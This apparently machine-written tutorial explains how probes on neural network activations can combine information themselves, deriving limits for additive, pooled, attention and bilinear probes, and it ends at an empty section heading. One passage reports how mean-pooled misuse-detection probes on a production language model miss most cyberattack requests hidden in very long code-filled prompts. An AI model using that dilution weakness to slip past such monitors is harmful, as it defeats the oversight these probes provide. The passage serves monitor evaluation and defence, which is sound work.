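# Probes that pool across positions, and how to tell whether the network or the probe combined the information

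## What probes read, and what it means for a network to combine regions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and produces new ones, which anyone with access to the network can record for a given input. A probe is a small model that researchers train on these recordings to predict some property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion or whether a request to a chatbot is an attempt at fraud. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the recorded numbers contain information about the property in a form the probe can use.

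Many properties depend on several parts of the input, and researchers often want to know at which layer the network combines them. The probe's design matters here because a probe that reads many positions in a layer can combine the parts itself.

### Activations, positions and an image with two lamps

A layer's output is usually arranged as a grid for an image or a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a text. Each place in that arrangement is a position, and the vector of numbers the layer outputs there is the activation at that position.

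Suppose an image of 8 by 8 cells has two lamps in the same row, in columns 2 and 7. Each lamp is independently on with probability 1/2. Let $a$ be 1 if the left lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and define $b$ the same way for the right lamp. The label $y$ is 1 when both lamps are on and 0 otherwise, so $y = ab$. Someone who sees only the left lamp can predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time, because the label is certainly 0 when that lamp is off and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is on.

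The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $c$, and outputs "yes" if the total, $w \cdot h + c$, is above zero. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each of many layers of image networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

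### How information gets from one position to another

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, each layer computes the new activation at a position from a small neighbourhood of that position, typically 3 by 3. The part of the input that can influence an activation is its receptive field, and it grows with depth. After one such layer a position can depend on cells up to one column away, after two layers on cells up to two columns away, and after $\ell$ layers on cells up to $\ell$ columns away. The lamps stand five columns apart. A position in column 4 is two columns from the left lamp and three from the right one, so it can depend on both from layer 3 onwards. No position can do so at layer 2. The left lamp's own position has to wait until layer 5 before anything about the right lamp can reach it. (Real networks also shrink the grid as they go, and after each halving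 a step of one position covers twice as many input cells.)

A transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models, works differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, set out the two components of each layer. The attention component moves information across positions. One attention head adds to position $t$ the sum

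$$\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V h_{t'},$$

where $h_{t'}$ is the activation at position $t'$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ select and rewrite what to carry over, and the weight $A_{t,t'}$ says how strongly position $t$ draws on position $t'$. The other component, a small network called an MLP, then transforms each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Attention is therefore the only route between positions, but it covers any distance in one step. (In most language models it runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.) The architecture rules out very little after the first layer, and where the lamps meet depends on what the network has learned.

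Integration begins at the first layer where the activation at a single position depends on both $a$ and $b$. This is a property of the network, whether or not anyone trains a probe. Before that layer, every activation depends on $a$ alone, on $b$ alone or on neither, so the network encodes the regions separately. Suppose that attention first carries the left bit to the right lamp's position in layer 4 of a transformer. The MLP of layer 4 can then compute $ab$ there. At layer 3 the network may have represented each lamp perfectly, but it had not yet combined them.

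A network can also combine regions very late. Many image networks average their activations over the whole grid just before the final classifier. Such a network could represent the lamps separately in every grid layer and combine the information about them only in that last step.

### Three ways of reading a layer

A researcher who wants to probe a layer has to decide which positions to feed to the probe. With $N$ positions and activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$, the linear versions look like this:

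| Probe | What it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-position | the activation at one position | $w \cdot h_p + c$ |
| Concatenated | all activations joined into one long vector, with separate weights for each position | $\sum_p w_p \cdot h_p + c$ |
| Pooled (mean) | the average of all activations | $w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p + c$ |

Other pooled probes replace the mean with the maximum over positions, or with a weighted average whose weights the probe learns. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the mean dilutes a signal present at only a few tokens, while the maximum strengthens such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. A probe that reads only the last token is a single-position probe, although language model researchers often call this pooling too.

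We can also run the mean-pooled probe on the lamps before any network has processed them. The activation at each cell is then its brightness, which is 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 otherwise. The average over the 64 cells is $(a+b)/64$, which equals $2/64$ when both lamps are on and at most $1/64$ otherwise, so a threshold of $1.5/64$ always gives the right label. The concatenated probe does equally well with a weight of 1 on each lamp's cell and a threshold of 1.5. The best single-position probe gets 75% accuracy.

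A pooled probe may therefore combine the information itself. A researcher who trained one at layer 2 of the convolutional network could find 100% accuracy and wrongly report that the network had combined information about the two lamps by that layer, where no receptive field yet covers both. The probe cannot do this for every label. For example, thresholding the average once cannot distinguish lamps that match from lamps that don't. Which labels each kind of probe can compute unaided must be derived separately.

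Researchers often pool to keep probes small. In the first layers of Inception v3, Alain and Bengio counted a few million numbers per image, enough to make a single probe take up gigabytes. For ResNet-50, they averaged each layer over height and width, which reduces a layer of 14 by 14 positions with 1,024 numbers each from about 200,000 numbers to 1,024. Their probes' error on the image classes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. This was a sensible way to measure how easily a linear classifier can tell the classes apart at each depth, but it wouldn't reliably show where ResNet-50 assembles an object from its parts, since the probe can add evidence for an ear at one position to evidence for a tail at another. Averaging also leaves only three numbers at the input, the mean red, green and blue, compared with 2,048 at the last block, so part of the improvement with depth may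 come from the probe having more numbers to use.

### Decoding from the retina

Neuroscientists have worried about a version of this for much longer. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes the neuroscientist David Cox as saying that the activity of the cells that carry signals out of the eye already contains everything the visual system can act on, and that later processing can only lose information. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore recognise faces or cars from the retina. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) brought the point to machine learning under the name "decoding from the retina", noting that the decoder's success would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

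The formal version is the data processing inequality. If layer 2 is computed from layer 1 and from nothing else, then

$$I(y; \text{layer 2}) \le I(y; \text{layer 1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For the lamps, the label carries about 0.81 bits of uncertainty and the raw pixels remove all of it. No later layer can do better. If the probe has no limits, its accuracy is therefore as high at the input as anywhere else, and decodability alone locates nothing.

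The usual answer is to limit the decoder, most often to a linear one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that if a linear decoder succeeds, a single downstream neuron with access to enough of the activity could read the information too, and in that sense the information is "explicit". They also warn that a linear decoder that has to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog will succeed even on the retina, because any two images produce different patterns there. Only a test on new cats and new dogs can show whether the activity distinguishes the categories.

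Ritchie and colleagues argue that restricting a classifier to be linear helps less than one might hope, because linear classifiers also pick up whatever happens to distinguish the conditions. They cite a brain-scanning study in which a classifier decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from V5/MT, the area that specialises in motion.

Requiring the probe to be linear doesn't help in the lamp example. Averages and weighted sums are linear operations, so the restriction prevents elaborate computation within one activation but still lets the probe add across positions. A later attention head could form much the same sum, so the pooled probe's success does show that the network represents both bits in a convenient form, perhaps one step from being combined. But it doesn't settle the original question of whether the network has combined them.

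However, the inequality applies only to whole layers, so information about the label can still grow at a single position. At the input, the right lamp's position reveals about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. If attention later brings the left bit there, the same position can reveal all 0.81. Someone looking for integration wants to detect this growth.

### Detecting a property and locating a computation

Whether pooling is a mistake depends on what the probe is for. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about neuroscience. Researchers who want to predict from brain data whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease have no reason to restrict the decoder. Researchers who ask whether an early or a late layer of a network better matches a brain area have a reason to restrict the mapping, because a powerful enough one can turn the early layer's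 features into the late layer's and erase the difference. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish between properties that the network has encoded in an activation and properties that a probe can compute from it. They accept probes as safety filters, which are used to flag danger rather than explain it.

When a probe is used to monitor for misuse, it makes no difference whether the network or the probe combined the evidence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Google's language model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts and tested on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of the long attacks, which is unsurprising, since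 a 500-token request contributes less than a thousandth of an average over 900,000 tokens. A plain attention probe, which learns attention weights over the whole prompt, missed 87.88%. The team's preferred design computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3.03%, but its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts was 1.23%, against 0.5% for the mean and zero for the plain attention probe. Training the plain attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its misses to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost.

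*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of gain, in calibration. It probes a language model that forecasts news events, to estimate whether each of the model's answers will turn out correct. The best-calibrated probe multiplies pairs of learned features at each position and averages the products over the text. Its confidence differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. The two ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well. The paper justifies pooling on the grounds that it "recovers signal that no single position retains". That is a good reason to pool in a forecasting tool, but because the probe itself combines signal from different positions, it cannot show that the network had gathered that signal anywhere.

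Even for detection, pooling does not always help. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared pooled and last-token probes on one 8-billion-parameter model, scoring each probe by how often it ranks a positive example above a negative one. For high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the text, mean pooling scored 0.774 on unfamiliar data and the best last-token probe 0.687. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, because the replies in the data differ mainly in their final word. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons and mean pooling did not do significantly better, though the probes were trained only on the last token.

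The choice of pooling can change where in a network a probe appears to find information. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model to suppress a concept, and measured how well a probe could recover the concept at each layer. With last-token reading, the effect was brief and confined to early layers, but with mean pooling it persisted through nearly the whole network. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information is broadly distributed, but there may be a simpler explanation. A prompt that forbids a concept normally has to name it, so the average includes the position of that word. That position can carry the word's identity through many layers without the network having spread it to other positions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that a gain from mean pooling does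 not show whether the useful information came from one part of the sequence or from combining several.

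## Working out what a probe can compute from separate regions

Suppose that at some layer a network encodes two regions separately, one with the value $a$ and the other with the value $b$, so that no activation depends on both. A probe may still be able to predict some labels that depend on both regions. For each kind of probe, we can work out which ones with simple algebra, without training the probe.

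Two assumptions keep the algebra short. The first is that activations represent the values cleanly, for instance with a separate direction for each value, so a linear score can assign any number to any value. The second is that everything else that varies in the input is unrelated to $a$ and $b$. Noisier activations would lower a probe's accuracy but not raise the limits derived below.

### Sums of local scores

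A linear concatenated probe adds up one term $w_p \cdot h_p$ per position. We can group these terms by region. The positions in the first region contribute a total that depends only on $a$, the positions in the second contribute a total that depends only on $b$, and the rest contribute a constant:

$$\sum_p w_p \cdot h_p + c = f(a) + g(b) + c'.$$

A probe is additive if its decision depends on a sum like this. The functions $f$ and $g$ can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as each depends on only one region.

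For the two lamps, $f(a) = a$ and $g(b) = b$ give AND with a threshold of 1.5, as before, and OR with a threshold of 0.5. With more lamps, the sum counts how many are on, so a threshold can pick out "at least four lamps are on" or "most lamps are on". Unequal weights allow other labels, such as "the left lamp is on and the right one is off", which holds only when $a - b$ exceeds 0.5. A linear concatenated probe can predict all of these labels perfectly from separately encoded regions.

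A mean-pooled linear probe does much the same with one set of weights for all positions. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, their order doesn't matter:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p\Big) + c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(w \cdot h_p + c\big).$$

The left side is the score of the average activation, and the right side is the average of the scores at each position. Bajwa and Poesio compute the right side in their language model, which also shows them how much each token contributed. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies the identity to image classifiers that end in an average over positions followed by a single linear layer. Such a classifier's "spider" score for a photograph is exactly the mean of the "spider" scores at each grid cell. Karjauv used the cell scores to look for information lost in the averaging. On a collection of photographs that classifiers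 tend to get wrong, ResNet-50 named the right class for 7.2% of images, but the right class came first in at least one cell for 38.9% of them.

The identity holds whatever the activations contain, so it does not show that they are separately encoded. Karjauv's results include a good example. In Swin, an image transformer, the correct class came first in at least one background cell in 89.2% of images. When Karjauv masked the object, this fell to 35.8%. Much of the evidence in the background had apparently come from the object, which means that the network had moved it there. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. (Masked photographs are unlike the ones these networks learned from, so the exact sizes of the drops deserve some caution.)

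Sharing weights between positions limits what a probe can distinguish. If the lamps' activations differ only in whether the lamp is on, then "left on, right off" and "left off, right on" have the same mean, and no probe that reads the mean can tell them apart. To make the means differ, the activations have to represent value and position jointly, for instance with a direction for "lit lamp on the left". Adding a position signal to each activation, as many transformers do, isn't enough by itself, because if every activation is the sum of a value part and a position part, the position parts add the same constant to every mean. A network can compute a joint representation at a single position, without combining information from the two lamps.

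Sums of local scores can predict more than toy labels. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested them on photographs. Their network, BagNet, scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, its top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches, they included it for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an early deep network without this restriction. BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the person holding it. Because it never compares distant patches, an image of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

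Brendel and Bethge trained the whole of BagNet for this task, so a linear probe on the frozen early layers of another network would probably score lower. But their result shows that object class is largely predictable by adding up evidence from small patches. High accuracy from a pooled probe on object classes is therefore weak evidence that the network has combined parts into objects.

### The 75% limit for "same or different"

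Some labels cannot be computed by any additive probe. Let $a$ and $b$ each take one of $K$ values, such as colours, and let the label be "same" when $a = b$ and "different" otherwise. Half the examples are "same", and within each half all pairs are equally common. An additive probe computes $S(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$ and predicts "same" when this is positive.

Pick any two different values $u$ and $v$ and consider the four pairs $(u,u)$, $(v,v)$, $(u,v)$ and $(v,u)$. Writing out the sums gives

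$$S(u,u) + S(v,v) = f(u)+f(v)+g(u)+g(v)+2c = S(u,v) + S(v,u).$$

To get all four pairs right, the probe would need two positive scores on the left and two scores of zero or less on the right. The two sides could not then be equal, so the probe gets at least one pair wrong. With the values 0 and 1, this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of what a linear classifier cannot learn.

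An additive probe gets at least one pair wrong in each group of four, which limits its overall accuracy. There are $K(K-1)/2$ ways to choose $u$ and $v$, and each gives one group. A "different" pair has probability $1/(2K(K-1))$ and belongs to one group. A "same" pair has probability $1/(2K)$ and belongs to $K-1$ groups. Dividing its probability equally among those groups gives each one $1/(2K(K-1))$. All four pairs in a group then have equal weight, and the groups together account for all the probability. The probe is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the total probability, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

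A concatenated probe can reach this limit. If the values are numbered from 1 to $K$, the probe can answer "same" when $a - b + \tfrac12 > 0$, that is, when $a$ is at least as large as $b$. This rule is right for all the "same" pairs and half of the "different" ones.

A mean-pooled probe usually can't. If its activations don't represent value and place jointly, both regions get the same function, and the score has the form $x_a + x_b$, with one number $x$ per value. Suppose $m$ of the $K$ values have a positive $x$. The probe is right about "same" pairs only for those $m$ values, and it is wrong about every "different" pair formed from two of them. The best it can do with the remaining pairs is to get them all right, which gives an accuracy of

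$$\frac12 + \frac{m(K-m)}{2K(K-1)}.$$

This is largest when $m$ is about half of $K$. The limit is 75% for two values, 67% for four and 64% for ten, and it approaches 62.5% as the number of values grows.

Training will usually find a probe that performs worse than these limits allow. Probes are mostly fitted by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that the predicted probabilities match the labels. Here the label is "same" half the time for every value of $a$, and also for every value of $b$. At zero weights, the average slope of the loss with respect to the weights at position $p$ is $\mathbb{E}[(\tfrac12 - y)\,h_p]$, where $y$ is 1 for "same". This is zero because $h_p$ depends on at most one region, and neither region alone is correlated with the label. The loss is convex, so a point with zero slope is the best fit. Given plenty of data, logistic regression therefore predicts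 a probability of one half for every pair.

On a finite sample, the scores will be slightly off zero and their signs will be random. Accuracy on new data then averages 50% over repeated runs. When each region has only two values, there are four pairs to get right, so accuracy in a single run can be 25%, 50% or 75%. The loss is a better guide in that case. The probe has learned nothing if its loss on new data stays near $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ per example.

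Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) derive the same restriction in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, as part of a theory of how models handle new combinations of familiar parts. They note that when the label is whether two items are equivalent, a linear readout of separately represented components cannot even fit its training data.

The derivation does not require $f$ and $g$ to be linear. A probe that applies a neural network to each position and then averages the outputs is still additive, so the 75% limit applies to it too. If an additive probe clearly exceeds 75% on a balanced test of this kind, the activations it reads are not separately encoded.

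### Minsky and Papert on sums of local evidence

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out much of this theory in the 1960s. They studied the perceptron, an early learning machine that runs many small tests on an image and adds up the results with adjustable weights. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) classifies properties of black-and-white figures by their order. The order of a property is the smallest $k$ for which a weighted sum of tests, each looking at no more than $k$ points, can decide it.

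AND, OR and "at least $M$ points are black" have order 1. "Exactly one of these two points is black" and "exactly $M$ points are black" have order 2. Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, needs a test that looks at every point of the image. *Perceptrons* proves that if a property of order 1 stays the same when the figure moves around the image, it can only be a threshold on the number of black points. The mean-pooled probe on the raw lamp image has the same restriction.

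A probe on a network's layer reads activations rather than single points, and each activation may be a complicated function of a whole patch. Minsky and Papert's "diameter-limited" perceptron matches this more closely. Each of its tests can compute any function of a patch of limited width. In a convolutional network, the activation at one position is a collection of such tests, and the width is the receptive field. A linear probe on that layer cannot decide anything that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot, whether the probe concatenates the positions or averages them.

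*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) proves that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof applies the "same or different" argument to four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No test covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add. If the machine classifies the first three figures correctly, each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. Both changes together raise it further, so the machine wrongly accepts the fourth figure as connected.

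Their list of what local sums *can* do is just as useful for judging a probe. A diameter-limited perceptron can recognise whether a drawing consists of exactly one triangle. It adds 1 for every patch that contains a corner and a very large number for every patch that contains anything other than a corner, a plain line, a solid area or blank space. It accepts totals below 4, so it also accepts a blank picture. If a probe trained on a layer with small receptive fields detected triangles, the result would be equally consistent with a layer that represents whole shapes and one that detects only corners and line ends.

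An additive probe that can compute two properties separately may be unable to compute whether both hold. For an image divided into three large areas A, B and C, the properties "A has more black points than C" and "B has more black points than C" each have order 1. But Minsky and Papert show that the order of their conjunction grows without limit as the areas grow. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 2009) later amended the proof.

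### Attention and maximum pooling

Attention probes look more powerful than averages, since they choose which positions to read. With a single attention head and a linear readout, however, the decision is still additive. The probe learns a query vector $q$ that determines the weights and a value vector $v$ that determines what to read, and it answers "yes" when

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}\,(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}} > \tau.$$

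The denominator is always positive, so we can multiply both sides by it and collect the terms:

$$\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}\,(v \cdot h_j - \tau) > 0.$$

Every term now depends on one position. A single-head attention probe on separately encoded regions therefore cannot exceed 75% accuracy on "same or different". With many values, the lower limits for mean pooling apply, because the head uses the same function at every position. The limit holds at every threshold $\tau$, so the rate of correct "same" answers can exceed the rate of false ones by at most 0.5. This keeps the probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "same" example above a random "different" one, at or below 0.875.

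The maximum of a single score is additive too. It exceeds $\tau$ exactly when at least one position has a score above $\tau$, so we can assign each position a 1 if its score is above $\tau$ and a 0 otherwise, then check whether the sum is positive.

Two heads or two maxima are enough to overcome the limit. Suppose one detector outputs 1 if some lamp is off and another outputs 1 if some lamp is on. The first detector works only if the activation at an unlit lamp differs from the one at an empty cell. The two outputs add up to 2 when the lamps differ and to 1 when they match. Ordinary max pooling, which takes the maximum of each number in the activation separately, provides both detectors if the layer has one number for "off" and another for "on". Similarly, if the layer has one number per colour, the maxima add up to the number of distinct colours present. A linear readout can then separate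 "same" from "different" because a maximum counts two red objects once, whereas a mean counts them twice.

Two attention heads can do it for any number of values. Let a score $s$ assign a different number to each value, and let both heads read out $s$ from the two regions. The first uses attention weights $e^{\beta s}$, which favour the larger score, and the second uses $e^{-\beta s}$, which favour the smaller. Writing $d = s(a) - s(b)$, the first output minus the second is

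$$d \,\tanh(\beta d / 2).$$

This is zero when the regions match and positive when they differ, for any positive $\beta$.

Current probes include both kinds. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax takes a separate maximum for each head and adds them up, so with two or more heads it is not additive. Their attention probes also sum over heads. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe has a single query, but they train it from three random starting points and average the three scores. The average has three different denominators, so it is in effect a three-head probe, and the argument above no longer covers it. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, since each of the three learns the whole task by itself and nothing in its training pushes it to specialise.

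Image researchers often deliberately use probes with several attention heads. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many attention probes on frozen image models and proposes one with several learned queries. This probe outperformed linear probes and earlier attention probes, and its queries tended to specialise in different parts of the object. That specialisation is a serious drawback when the aim is to find where information is combined, because the probe itself can combine what its queries read from different parts.

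Whether a probe is additive depends on more than its number of heads. SimPool, one of the methods in that comparison, has a single head but computes its query from the mean of all activations. Its attention weight at each position therefore depends on every other position, so its output is no longer a sum of separate terms for each position. Another method, from the video model V-JEPA, adds a small network after pooling, which also makes the probe non-additive.

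### Products and hidden layers

A bilinear probe multiplies numbers from one activation by numbers from another. If each value has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the rest, then $h_1 \cdot h_2$ is 1 when the regions match and 0 when they differ. "Same or different" is then trivial. Squaring the mean of the two activations works equally well, since

$$\Big\|\frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{1 + h_1 \cdot h_2}{2},$$

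which is 1 for "same" and 0.5 for "different".

If a probe multiplies numbers within each activation and then averages the products, it remains additive across positions, because each product depends on only one position. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues works this way, so it can add up evidence from different parts of a text but cannot compare them.

The same applies to probes with a hidden layer. On the mean of the lamps' activations, or equivalently on the count $t = a + b$, two hidden units are enough:

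$$\max(0, t) - 2\max(0, t-1)$$

is 1 when exactly one lamp is on and 0 otherwise. If the hidden layer comes before the averaging, the probe is additive and cannot exceed 75%. The name "MLP probe" does not tell a reader which of the two it is. Kramár and colleagues describe theirs in words as a network applied to the pooled activation, but their formula applies the network at each position and then averages.

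Minsky and Papert considered a two-layer machine whose tests are perceptrons that each see the whole image. They showed that it can compute parity with only as many tests as there are points in the image, but they expected that connectedness would still need an impractical number.

The table gives the best accuracy each probe can reach on separately encoded regions. Each lamp is on or off with equal probability, and the last column uses ten equally common values and balanced classes. For the pooled probes, the activations do not represent value and place jointly.

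| Probe | Two lamps: both on | Three lamps: most on | Left on, right off | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-position, any kind | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Linear, on the concatenated activations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Linear, on the mean | 100% | 100% | 75% | 64% |
| Hidden layer at each position, then mean | 100% | 100% | 75% | 64% |
| One attention head, linear readout | 100% | 100% | 75% | 64% |
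| Maximum of one score | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 64% |
| Separate maximum for each number, linear readout | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Two attention heads, linear readout | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Products or hidden layer on the mean | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Products or hidden layer on the concatenated activations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The maximum does badly on "most on" because it cannot distinguish one lit lamp from two.

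These are limits on what a probe could compute with ideal weights, and a trained probe may not find those weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a related result for models that apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to their input and learn only a linear readout. If any two inputs are similar only to the extent that they share components, such a model can fit any label on the pairs $(a, b)$ it has seen, but its output on unseen pairs reduces to $f(a) + g(b)$.

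If each value has its own direction, a bilinear probe's score for the pair $(a,b)$ is a single entry $W_{ab}$ of its weight matrix. Training adjusts that entry only if the pair occurs in the training data, so the probe memorises a table of pairs, and training on red and blue doesn't change its score for red and green.

Testing on new pairs will therefore identify some powerful probes, but not all. The max-pooled probe has one weight per colour, which it can learn from any pair containing that colour, so it can count distinct colours correctly in combinations that were absent from training. The theorem also does not cover a probe whose hidden layer changes during training. Real activations for similar values, such as orange and red, often overlap, which gives even a fixed transformation some basis for generalising.

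### Accuracy that rises with depth

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy layer by layer and treat the layer where it rises as the one where the network computes the property. In the lamp example, accuracy can rise this way without the network integrating any information.

Suppose that at an early layer a probe can decode each lamp separately with accuracy $p$, with independent errors, and that it predicts "both on" when it decodes both as on. If both lamps are on, it is right with probability $p^2$. If exactly one is on, it is wrong when it decodes that one correctly and the other incorrectly, which has probability $p(1-p)$. If neither is on, it is wrong only when it makes two errors, with probability $(1-p)^2$. Averaging over the four equally likely cases gives

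$$\frac{p^2 + 2\,[1 - p(1-p)] + [1 - (1-p)^2]}{4} = \frac{1 + p^2}{2}.$$

The accuracy for AND is 82% with $p = 0.80$ and 99% with $p = 0.99$. It therefore rises by 17 percentage points if later layers represent each lamp more cleanly, as one would expect while the network is still identifying what is in each part of the image. This rise occurs even though no information about one lamp reaches the other lamp's position at any layer.

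The next table adds a probe with a hidden layer. This probe predicts "same" when the two decoded bits agree, and it is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Accuracy for each lamp | Both on, linear probe | Same or different, probe with hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 58% |
| 80% | 82% | 68% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 82% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

Below about 71% accuracy per lamp, the linear probe does best by always answering "no", which is right 75% of the time. The first column of results therefore starts flat and then climbs, which on a plot could easily look like a computation that begins at a particular layer. The second column climbs by 40 points. No additive probe can compute the label in that case, but the probe with the hidden layer computes it from two increasingly reliable bits.

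### Why failure can tell more than success

A linear concatenated probe includes every linear single-position probe, since setting the weights for all other positions to zero gives the probe for position $p$. So if no choice of weights lets the concatenated probe predict the label, no single position represents the label in a linearly readable form. But a successful concatenated probe doesn't show that any single position does, because for labels like AND the probe may be adding up information from separate regions.

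This argument applies to the best possible weights, and a trained probe may fall well short of them. The ResNet-50 layer that Alain and Bengio averaged has about 200,000 numbers per image, so a concatenated probe needs about as many weights. With 10,000 training images, it could probably fit any labels, including random ones, and then fail on new images even if one position represents the property perfectly. Researchers can check for this by also training the single-position probes. If any of them beats the concatenated probe on new data, the concatenated probe failed because of too little data or how it was trained, and its failure is not evidence about the network. Even if the best possible weights also fail, the network may have combined the regions in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

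We learn much less when a mean-pooled probe fails, because it can't read a single position on its own. Suppose a network computes whether two regions differ and stores the answer at one of 64 positions, as 1 for "different" and 0 for "same" along some direction. The other 63 positions have independent noise along that direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe at the right position reads the answer perfectly. In the sum over all positions, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$, so a threshold halfway between the two answers gives an accuracy of about 52.5%. A researcher who tried only the mean-pooled probe would probably conclude that the layer has no information about whether the regions differ.

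## Choosing a property that the probe cannot assemble by itself

A probe that reads many positions can still give good evidence that the network combined the information if the probe's label cannot be computed by adding up contributions from each region. For example, the label could be "the lamps match" but not "both lamps are on". The researcher also has to balance the data so that neither region predicts the label alone, test on combinations of values that were absent from training, and keep the probe additive.

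### How to check a label

For two regions there is a simple test. Draw a table with a row for each value of the first region and a column for each value of the second, and write the label, 1 or 0, in each cell. Then look for two rows and two columns that cross in this pattern or its mirror image:

$$\begin{matrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{matrix}$$

If the pattern occurs anywhere, no additive probe can get every pair right, for the same reason as with "same or different". If it never occurs, some additive probe can, because whenever two rows differ, one has all the 1s of the other and more. Sorting the columns by their number of 1s, largest first, therefore turns every row into a run of 1s followed by 0s. The label is then 1 exactly when the column's place in this order is no greater than the number of 1s in the row, which a probe can check by subtracting the place from the number of 1s.

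Some labels that sound relational fail the test. "The left number is larger" never produces the crossed pattern, and a probe can compute it by subtracting one number from the other. The same goes for "the cup is to the left of the plate". If the activation at each object represents what the object is and where it is, the probe can subtract the cup's horizontal coordinate from the plate's. Labels that pass include "the two objects have the same colour" and "exactly one of the two sentences is negated", which both produce the crossed pattern. With three or more regions, a crossed pattern between any two of them, with the rest held constant, still rules out additive probes, but its absence no longer guarantees that an additive probe will work.

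A single crossed pattern in a large table is of little use because it forces an error on only one pair in four, and those pairs may be rare. "Same or different" works well because, with balanced data, crossed patterns account for all the examples.

### Balancing the data and holding out combinations

Two colours drawn independently from a set of 16 match only one time in 16, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 93.75% of the time. Matching pairs therefore have to make up half the data. Each colour must also be equally common among matching and non-matching pairs. If 70% of the red objects belong to matching pairs, red alone is evidence for "same", and an additive probe can use it.

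The balance has to hold in the training set and the test set separately. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post about probing language models, reports some accuracies well below 50%, which commenters attribute to how the data were split. Suppose half the statements about India are true. If a random split puts more of the true ones in the training set, the test set is left with more false ones. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then does worse than chance.

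Holding out combinations is awkward for "same or different" because each value has only one matching pair. If the researcher removes red with red from training, every remaining red object belongs to a "different" pair, so red is no longer balanced across the two labels. The researcher can instead keep some colours out of the probe's training and test on those. Another option is to vary a second property, such as shape. The researcher can train the probe to detect "same colour" on squares and circles, then test it on stars and crosses, so that every colour appears in both sets.

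An additive probe cannot memorise pairs of separately encoded values, so with such a probe the held-out test mainly shows whether the network represents sameness in general or something specific to each pair. With a non-additive probe, the test is only a partial safeguard.

### Vision transformers that judge whether objects match

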